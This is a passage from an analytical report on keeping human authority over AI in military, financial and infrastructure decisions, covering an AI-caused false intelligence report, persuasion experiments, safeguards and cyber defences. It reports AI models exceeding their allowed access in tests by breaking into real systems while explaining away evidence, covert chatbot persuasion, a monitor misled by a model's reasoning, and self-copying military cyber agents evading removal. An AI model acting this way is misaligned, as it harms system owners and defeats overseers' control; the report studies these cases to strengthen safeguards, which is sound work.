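Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that the Chinese ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Keating thought CNN had not made clear exactly how the analyst behind the report used AI, but Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out the main steps from CNN's account. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, asked a chatbot about intelligence relating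 to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to write up this conclusion in the military's usual format for intelligence reports. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

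CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The error looks like an ordinary malfunction. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the chatbot had an aim of its own or that anyone was trying to deceive the military. A rule about who may order a boarding would not have caught the error, since people made every decision. The report's format probably contributed to the damage, because readers of a standard intelligence report assume that an analyst has weighed the sources. Schuler adds that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no single standard for checking the results.

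### Four mechanisms of influence

An adviser can choose what reaches the decision-maker. Suppose a minister asks an AI system to summarise 40 expert opinions on a new dam. The system's summary correctly lists 39 of them as supporting the project, but omits an engineer's finding of a crack in the rock below the site. The minister then has no reason to ask about the crack. Ordinary databases can have the same effect, as in Minab, where an analyst's note about the school was stored in a system that was not connected to the main military database.

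Framing changes how the options look without hiding any of them. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, doctors chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 84% chose surgery when they read survival rates, but only half did when they read the same figures as death rates. An AI system that drafts a general's options could have a similar effect if it described one plan by the soldiers it would save and another by the soldiers it would lose. It could also add an extreme option that makes the next most violent one look moderate.

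Direct persuasion means arguing for a conclusion. For example, a grid operator wants to postpone maintenance on a power line, and the AI system counters each of the operator's reasons until the operator gives in. The system may well be right, but the operator may give in because the system always has another answer, whether or not its answers are good.

Dependence builds more slowly. A finance ministry that uses an AI system's forecasts for ten years may stop employing people who can make their own. The minister can still reject a forecast but has nothing to put in its place. Sometimes the skills disappear for other reasons, and AI then fills the gap. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, said military targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.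 As early as 2017, he could barely find people for these jobs.

People may not mind relying too heavily on AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users rated conversations higher when this risk was greater. Asking officials whether they are happy with their AI adviser is therefore a poor test of whether they rely on it too much.

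### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did an average of eight hours of paid research and could win a £1,000 prize. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

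The debaters then spent up to eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

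AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come mostly from the number of factual claims it makes, which averaged about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. An official who reads a long AI briefing against a deadline may have the same difficulty. An easy precaution would be to limit the briefing's length and require a source for each claim.

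In one test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with an unrelated chat. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect of AI on policy opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points after five to ten months.

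Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved support by 21 points. The covert arguments did have a detectable effect on a broader measure based on three questions, but it was about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

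The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the targeted users, and 40% of those users never encountered the subject. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings did not change their minds more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Targeted users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

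Slanted answers seem to persuade people more when they have come to discuss the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to talk about social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes about five times as far as eight weeks of covert argument about basic income, and about 60% of its effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ.

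### From voters to ministers, generals and grid operators

None of the people in these experiments had any power over the policies they discussed. A minister or a general usually knows more about the subject, has more at stake and hears from advisers who disagree with one another. Knowing more seems to help people resist AI persuasion only a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more.

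In other ways, officials may be easier to influence than voters. Voters rarely ask a chatbot about basic income, but a grid operator with an AI adviser may ask it about the grid all day, giving it many chances to influence the operator. The effect doesn't have to last either, because a general who must decide within the hour can be swayed by an argument that would wear off in a month. An adviser that knows an official well might also persuade them better by tailoring its arguments, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on how much personalisation helps.

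A few studies have tested officials and experts directly. In a study published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction to use in a decision. The civil servants followed it no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. However, the study took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

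Radiologists were less resistant to AI influence. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 of them rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced group rated about 82% of the images correctly and the least experienced group 80%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 46% and 20%, so experience gave only partial protection.

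Neither study resembles a military crisis or a failing power grid. The crisis simulations with language models tested the models rather than the leaders they might advise. Experiments on serving ministers or commanders who take AI advice are very hard to find. Without them, it would be reckless to assume that senior people are immune to AI influence. The most likely danger is a wrong or slanted answer to a question they asked, since the evidence for covert hints is much weaker.

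### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. In their account, economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, who can strike, refuse or leave. If AI systems do most of this work, the government can manage without these people's cooperation, and citizens lose this source of influence.

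The losses can reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money lobbying for laws that favour more of it, while people who have lost their jobs have less money to oppose them. This can happen even if no AI system has an aim that its developer would object to.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss politicians who formally decide on legislation but rely on AI for advice. If AI systems draft a bill, predict its effects and write the answers to voters' questions, legislators still vote, but on a choice the AI systems have largely shaped. If the advice is usually good, a legislator who ignores it will probably do worse than rivals who follow it, so they all have an incentive to depend on it.

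Critics doubt that this process is likely, or even that it would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, rates such scenarios as about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. It suggests that society might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge.

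That last suggestion depends on people keeping the ability to notice problems. A minister who follows good advice loses little as long as the ministry can recognise bad advice. If the forecasters have all left, the ministry may not find out that the forecasts have got worse until they have caused damage. So it may make sense to let AI do most of the forecasting while still employing people who can check it.

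Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios include feedback that pushes society towards catastrophe but leave out meaningful opposition that could slow it, such as political movements against AI. This is a good reason to doubt that a loss of control would be smooth or inevitable. But it is less reassuring about AI advice to officials, because voters are more likely to protest about losing their jobs than about a minister using AI to prepare for meetings.

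### Safeguards for advice

The evidence for safeguards comes mostly from laboratories and hospitals. It supports several precautions, though none of them strongly.

The simplest safeguard is for decision-makers to write down their own judgement before they see the AI system's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. Designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by having them decide first or wait, reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than showing them explanations did, but people disliked the most effective designs the most.

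Writing down a judgement takes a minute, so it is worth doing for most serious decisions, but it helps only if the person knows something the AI system has not told them.

An independent second source can help decision-makers catch an AI adviser's false claims. In 1979 and 1980, officers identified nuclear alarms as false by checking sensors whose data had not passed through the faulty equipment. As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI adviser makes a serious false claim in 2% of its reports, and a second source is wrong equally often but for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong about the same report only 0.04% of the time. If the second source shares enough data with the adviser to repeat half of its mistakes, both will be wrong about 1% of reports, 25 times as many.

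An AI model from another company may not be independent enough to check the first model's answer. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A better second source on a ship's cargo would be an inspection record from its last port, read by an officer who had not seen the chatbot's answer.

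A named dissenter has the job of arguing against the recommendation. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one who was playing the part. Someone who already has doubts is therefore a better choice, if there is one.

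Dissent can also become a routine that leaders ignore. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a department to challenge prevailing assessments, but Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. A dissenter needs direct access to the decision-maker and to the original sources, because someone who has read only the AI system's summary can raise few objections to it.

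Organisations can also record whether a claim or an option first came from a person or an AI system, which sources supported it, and who changed it afterwards. In the ship case, readers could have learned from a label on the cargo claim that a chatbot had produced it and that nobody had checked it. There is little direct evidence that such records improve decisions, but there is some evidence that accountability does. In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people showed less automation bias when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

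These records are more useful when officials also write down their own judgements first. Suppose a ministry's officials initially disagreed with their AI adviser in 200 cases, then adopted its view in 190 of them. That could be reasonable if the adviser is very good. To find out, reviewers can check how many of the 190 decisions turned out well and whether the officials saw new evidence before changing their minds.

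Velez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, independent audits of what chatbots write, since covert persuasion has to show up in the text. Some slants are obvious without an audit. In May 2025, users soon noticed when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. A slight preference for one defence contractor would be much harder for a single official to spot. An auditor could ask the adviser the same procurement question a hundred times with the contractors' names swapped and count how often the recommendation follows the name. If the adviser tailors its answers to each official, the auditor would have to run the test with that official's settings and history.

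These measures prevent dependence only if the organisation also keeps people who can do the work. A finance ministry could have its own staff produce one forecast in ten from scratch, before they see the AI system's version, and compare the results. This would add salary costs and reduce accuracy somewhat, but it would give the minister an alternative when a forecast looks wrong.

An organisation that applied every precaution to every decision would get little done, so it should save the full set for actions that are difficult to reverse, such as boarding another country's ship. It should also check early. The officials who stopped the boarding checked the underlying intelligence only after the aircraft had taken off. Checking it before the report went out would have been far safer.

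## Protecting critical systems from AI that was given no access

A power company can forbid an AI system from opening breakers, but the rule alone won't stop one that breaks into the control room's computers. The intruder might be the company's own system or one run by a criminal or a foreign government. Withholding authority from AI might seem pointless if it can break into any system.

### Unauthorised access in 2026

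On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth case that dated from January. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

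In all four of Anthropic's cases, testers asked a model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. But a configuration mistake left the connection open, and the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

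Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that the models tried to conceal anything or had any aim beyond the assigned task. One model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

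These cases are weak evidence that a model would break into a utility unprompted, because the testers had told the models to attack something. They are much better evidence that nobody should assume isolation works without checking it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate case in which British testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when it took a series of unauthorised actions online.

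The test in which two OpenAI models compromised the British AI Security Institute's hardened network is better evidence of the models' skill. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, while the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. But the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection. The network was also smaller than most companies', according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the setup error put the models roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

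The low price matters even if real defences are much better. At $168 per attempt, an attacker could try 1,000 networks for $168,000. If 99% of the attempts failed, the attacker would still get into ten. (The 99% is invented, and failed attempts may cost more than successful ones.)

Criminals are already using such tools. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). ThreatRoundup's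 *FBI* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and that the FBI names no victims and gives no count of incidents. The warnings don't show how many attacks succeed or whether any reached a plant's controls.

### From company networks to plant, weapons and payments

The computers that run a power station or water works should be on a separate network from the company's email, accounts and documents, so that breaking into the office network does not give an intruder control of the pumps. In practice the separation is often poor. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports an analysis by the security company Forescout, which found that plant devices often share part of a network with other company equipment.

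Some controllers can be reached from the internet. In August, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts to probe a type of Siemens controller that runs pumps and other machinery (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

AI models can also find their way around plant networks they have not seen before. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that models met every objective in eight scenarios that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory. Starting from a breach at the network's edge, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has some interest in alarming results. An intruder in a real plant would also have to get past interlocks and work out which commands do lasting damage.

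Weapons networks are harder to reach, because armed forces usually keep classified systems off the internet. Even so, in 2008 malware spread from a USB drive into the American military's classified networks. Encryption can protect what Torges calls the integrity of command by proving who sent an order, but not if an intruder controls the computer that signs the orders.

Banks settle payments with one another through a few closely guarded central systems, but the member banks are easier targets. In 2016 hackers broke into Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to SWIFT, the international payment messaging network, to request transfers of nearly $1 billion. They stole $81 million without breaking into SWIFT's central systems, because the orders came from a genuine member's account.

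The British test of the two OpenAI models therefore applies most directly to the offices of banks and utilities. Attackers often reach the more dangerous systems through these offices.

### Why authority and access need matching limits

A limit on authority is useful even if an intruder might get around it, because breaking in takes minutes or hours, which gives defenders a chance to notice.

The limit also makes an intrusion easier to spot. If an AI system has no authority to command circuit breakers, a single command from its account is enough to raise the alarm and block the account. A harmful command is much harder to pick out when the system sends thousands of legitimate ones a day.

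The alarm should depend only on what the system does, regardless of how it explains its actions. Anthropic tested whether various monitors would have caught its incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

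Protecting critical systems requires both rules that limit AI authority and security that enforces them. A utility might falsely assure its regulator that an AI system only advises, although the computer running it can reach the breakers. Without a rule limiting the AI system's authority, the utility could keep out every intruder and still lose power because the system misread a sensor.

For each decision it reserves for people, an organisation should therefore list every route a command could take to the equipment, including suppliers' maintenance links. It should then try those routes from the AI system's own computer instead of relying on a network diagram, since Anthropic's test instructions were wrong about the internet connection and the British institute gave its models more access than it intended.

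### Six defences

Most defences against an AI intruder also work against a human one, and several limit damage from ordinary faults.

| Defence | Outside intruder, human or AI | Insider acting alone | Plain fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing needless connections | Closes routes in | Little effect on someone already inside | Stops a fault from spreading along those routes |
| One-way data link | Blocks commands from the receiving side | Little effect on someone inside the plant | Keeps a faulty outside system from sending commands |
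| Physical key and two people | Stops remote changes | Stops changes unless the second person agrees | Catches some slips |
| Separate credentials for AI agents | Limits what a stolen login opens | Little effect on someone who issues the logins | Limits what a faulty agent can reach |
| Interlock that nobody can change remotely | Blocks commands outside its bounds | Same, unless the insider can reach the device | Same |
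| Rehearsed recovery | Shortens the damage | Shortens the damage | Shortens the damage |

**Removing needless connections** comes first because a removed connection needs no password, update or monitoring. For example, a supplier's maintenance link could be plugged in only during repairs. This is less convenient for staff, and it doesn't stop anything that people carry in, including software updates. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made more unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other organisations install, so they could reach a plant that has no internet connection. Staff should test updates on a separate machine before installing them.

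A one-way data link suits AI systems that need to read measurements but not control anything. Typically, a transmitter on the plant's side sends pulses of light down a fibre to a receiver, and the link has no hardware for sending anything back. An AI system on the receiving side can forecast demand or look for failing pumps, but it can't send a command through that link, however skilled it is at hacking. It can still give an operator bad advice. The link is also unsuitable for an AI system that has to set a generator's output.

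A physical key switch on a controller blocks changes until someone turns it, so it works only if staff turn it back afterward. In 2017 attackers put malicious software into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where someone had left the key switch in the position that allowed changes. Requiring two people to make a change adds protection against a corrupt insider, or an honest one whom an AI system has deceived, but it adds less if both people are looking at the same false screen.

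AI agents also need their own credentials, meaning the passwords or digital keys that let them into other systems. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. AIAIAI.FYI's *FBI lists 102 IP addresses tied to AI-driven attacks* (2026) advises replacing long-lived machine credentials with short-lived ones that open only what a task requires. A leaked password may work for months unless it is set to expire sooner, for example after an hour. If each agent has its own login, staff can also cancel one without locking out everyone else. These measures don't help if an intruder takes over the computer that issues the logins.

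An interlock like the one that limits a generator's output and how fast it can change works no matter who sends the command, provided nobody can alter its settings over a network. The simplest interlocks have no software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve on a boiler, which opens at a set pressure whatever command operators send. Many newer protective devices let engineers adjust them over a network, which saves trips but gives an intruder a way to loosen the limits.

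Operators need to be able to recover because some attacks will succeed. In December 2015 hackers opened breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled remote control of some substations. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. A company that had removed its manual controls, or no longer had staff who knew how to use them, would have taken longer. Operators also need clean copies of their controllers' programs, stored where an intruder cannot reach them, and practice in reinstalling them with the network disconnected. If the network stayed connected, an intruder still on it could attack each machine as soon as staff restored it.

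People may be too slow to contain an attack that takes 16 minutes. The FBI recommends automatic containment but human approval for payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). This makes sense in an office, where staff can easily reconnect a computer that the software cut off by mistake. But in a plant, disconnecting a control server could leave operators unable to see what the machines are doing. The software could instead cut the link between the office and the plant, and let the plant keep running on its local controls.

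### Whether AI helps defenders more

AI also helps defenders. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Developers of Linux, the operating system on many servers, had fixed more than 1,000 in the previous month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders have some lasting advantages. One repair can protect everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each network separately. A company can also have an AI system attack a copy of its own network and close the gaps before anyone else finds them.

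At that point officials had not seen exploitation rise along with the number of known flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true if attackers have partly replaced other methods with AI, but the period is too short to show whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. The problem is worse in industrial plants because they are slow to patch. The NCSC wants organisations to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), but a power station may have to wait months for a planned shutdown. Meanwhile, the published patch can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI Attacks on OT* (Ampyx Cyber, 2026) therefore argues that plant owners should concentrate on reducing what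 they expose to the internet, since that is the only step whose timing they control.

Defenders may get the best models before attackers do, but that lead probably won't last long. In 2025 AISI found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at hacking. It later found a narrower gap, though that comparison does not include the most recent advances. A utility should still plan for attackers to have a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, before the utility's next major refit.

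### Military AI cyber agents

Governments may build the most dangerous AI intruders. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe AI agents that would plan and carry out cyberattacks without human involvement. They argue that armed forces would aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water because threatening these services can coerce another country, and because an agent that retaliated automatically could deter attacks on a state that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

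Losing control of such an agent could be worse than losing control of an armed drone, because a drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while software can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar imagine an agent that spreads pieces of itself across many networks and rebuilds whatever defenders delete, so nobody could be sure they had removed all of it.

They acknowledge there was no public evidence of a fully autonomous agent of this kind. In 2025 they thought such an agent would be weakest at decisions in the final stage of an attack, such as what to disrupt and when. AI agents have since become much better at long technical tasks, so this weakness now looks like less of an obstacle. The British test did not examine whether a model could copy itself or survive on other people's computers.

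Dubber and Lazar argue that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because messages follow published formats. This is their reply to the possible objection that an autonomous agent would be too fragile to operate for long in unfamiliar networks. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two much simpler programs, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. Those attacks show that simple programs can do great harm, but they are little evidence of whether an autonomous agent would stay reliable for months.

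The size of advanced models is a bigger obstacle. These models need powerful chips that most office computers lack, and moving copies between machines creates a lot of network traffic. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that companies failed to notice in time, and suggest that an agent could install its larger parts only on machines with enough computing power. They concede that a model spread over distant machines would run slowly, but expect engineers to solve this within a few years. Until then, the owners of large data centres are well placed to find such an agent, since it would need their chips.

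A treaty might keep states from building these agents. Dubber and Lazar doubt that one would work, because cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state that reveals one to inspectors makes it useless. They also worry that a ban would make defenders complacent. Inspection is a real problem, but states could agree to a ban and still improve their defences. Governments also have their own reasons to control such weapons, including the risk of harm to their own countries. For example, NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, also hit Russian companies.

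A state that builds such an agent anyway could require an officer to approve each target and each destructive action, and could make the agent stop working unless it regularly receives a fresh code. Those limits would protect other countries only as long as the agent could not remove them. Dubber and Lazar therefore also recommend dividing infrastructure networks into separate parts and keeping manual controls and paper records, which would help whether the attacker was an army, a criminal or an AI agent that nobody controlled any more.

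## Keeping the limits in place under competition

Maintaining a limit on AI authority takes money and time every day, while the accident it is meant to prevent may never happen. A bank that wants a person to approve large payments has to employ that person, and a power company with a manual fallback has to train people to use it. If a competitor drops these precautions and nothing goes wrong for a year, managers will find the expense harder to defend.

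Organisations often weaken a limit by letting staffing fall until the check becomes a formality, but they seldom abolish the rule outright. Central Command's civilian-harm team, for instance, was down to one person when the war with Iran began. Fear of a rival speeds this up, because each side can only guess how much the other has automated.

### The American military's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins", and gave orders to match:

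- The armed forces should get the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
- The leading AI projects must report every month on how fast they deploy.
- A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Figures on usage and effect on missions will largely decide which AI projects keep their funding.
- Budget officials will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

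The last two orders could gradually weaken human checks without anyone deciding to remove them. An office that reserves a decision for people will record less use of AI. It could earn credit for preventing mistakes, since effects on missions also count, but prevented mistakes are hard to measure. Staff also need exercises without AI to stay able to work without it.

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting are "now treated as operational risks". He has a point, since slow testing can leave soldiers with a worse tool. But if speed is the only measure, a test that finds a dangerous fault also counts as a delay.

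On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems for all the armed forces. The Pentagon wants to replace some of its costly conventional systems with cheap AI-driven ones, according to The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). It hopes to launch the command by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress, according to Weeks's *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026). For fiscal 2027 it requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The money does not itself remove a human check, but if the Pentagon buys machines faster than it trains people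 to supervise them, each person will have more machines to watch.

### Rival armies and AI companies

Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones and other uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. Both already use software that selects targets and directs force, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to catch up faster. China's military has aimed for "intelligentised" warfare for several years, and in September 2025 it paraded new uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines through Beijing. Neither a parade nor the Pentagon's budget shows whether a person has to approve each attack, so American and Chinese planners have to guess at each other's practice. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in May 2026, but *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026)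 argues that each government still worries that restraint would give the other an advantage.

AI companies face similar pressure. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and two of its executives wrote of a global competition for AI leadership. Two months later OpenAI announced that it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to disclose any such change publicly. Still, under a rule like this, one company's weak safeguards can lead another to relax its own.

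The Pentagon adds pressure as a customer. Hegseth's January memo gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use", the term Anthropic refused, into every contract for AI services.

### When speed decides the outcome

"Speed wins" can mean deciding faster in battle or adopting new software faster, and the evidence for each is different.

An organisation can check whether a faster decision would help by asking what its rival would do in the time a human check takes. A missile approaching a ship would hit it in that time, so the outcome depends on speed. If nobody can name anything the rival would do, as with many strikes on fixed buildings, the organisation has not shown that it needs to decide faster.

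An exchange can slow all its traders at once. The American stock exchange IEX, for example, delays every incoming order by 350 millionths of a second, which makes being slightly faster than everyone else less profitable. In a war, there is no authority that can impose a similar delay on both sides.

Faster adoption has a measurable benefit. In METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, an army that takes 90 days to deploy a new model will be using one that handles tasks about two-thirds as long as the model used by an army that takes 30 days. That could be a serious handicap in finding flaws in an enemy's software, but it hardly matters for sorting maintenance records.

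Thirty days is also a short test. If one copy of a model ran nonstop for that long without a serious mistake, testers could be 95% confident only that it makes fewer than about one such mistake every 240 hours. An army in a hurry could partly compensate for the short test by running many copies at once in different situations.

### A two-player game

Suppose two rival armies each choose whether to keep human checks or automate. The numbers below are invented, and a higher one is better.

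| Choices | Without accident costs | If automating costs 2 in accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep checks | 3 each | 3 each |
| One automates alone | 4 for the automator, 1 for the other | 2 for the automator, 1 for the other |
| Both automate | 2 each | 0 each |

Without accident costs, the two armies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by automating, whatever its rival does. An army that automates gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its checks, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Both therefore automate and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept their checks.

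Automating also carries the risk that an army's own system attacks the wrong target or fails in some other way. If this risk lowers the payoff from automating by 2, an army whose rival keeps its checks gets 2 from automating and 3 from keeping its own checks. If the rival automates, the army gets 0 from automating and 1 from keeping its checks. The army therefore does better by keeping its checks, even if it expects its rival to cheat.

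In this game, automating always gains an army exactly 1 before accident losses. An army should keep its checks if it estimates its own accident losses at more than 1, and automate if it estimates them at less. Its beliefs can therefore matter as much as the actual losses. If the true loss is 2 but both armies estimate it at 0.5, both automate and each ends up with 0.

This mistake is easy to make when accidents are rare. Suppose the cost of 2 comes from a 2% chance, in each major operation, of an accident that costs 100. After 20 operations, an army has a 67% chance of having seen no accident, and may conclude that its system is safe. If five armies with similar systems and 20 operations each pooled their records, the chance that none had seen an accident would be only 13%. Pooled records could also show that a system is safer than people feared, in which case automating it might be the right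 choice.

Armies are reluctant to tell rivals how their weapons fail. They could start by telling allies, or by discussing accidents that outsiders already know about. Banks and power companies can share more, because a regulator can collect their reports and remove the names.

The game leaves out a lot:

- **Harm to others.** If three-quarters of the accident cost falls on civilians or other countries, the automator may count only 0.5 of the 2, and automate.
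- Automated forces can also set each other off, so the cost of an accident may be higher when both sides automate.
- An army is not one person. A contractor or an ambitious officer may gain from automation even when the country loses.
- Keeping checks earns 3 only if they work. Under nominal oversight, an army pays for the reviewers and still has most of the accident risk.

The game also happens only once, while real rivalries last for years. Suppose, without accident costs, that an army which automates alone gets 4 a year until its rival notices and automates too, after which both get 2. If the rivalry lasts *n* years and the rival takes *d* years to notice, the automator gets

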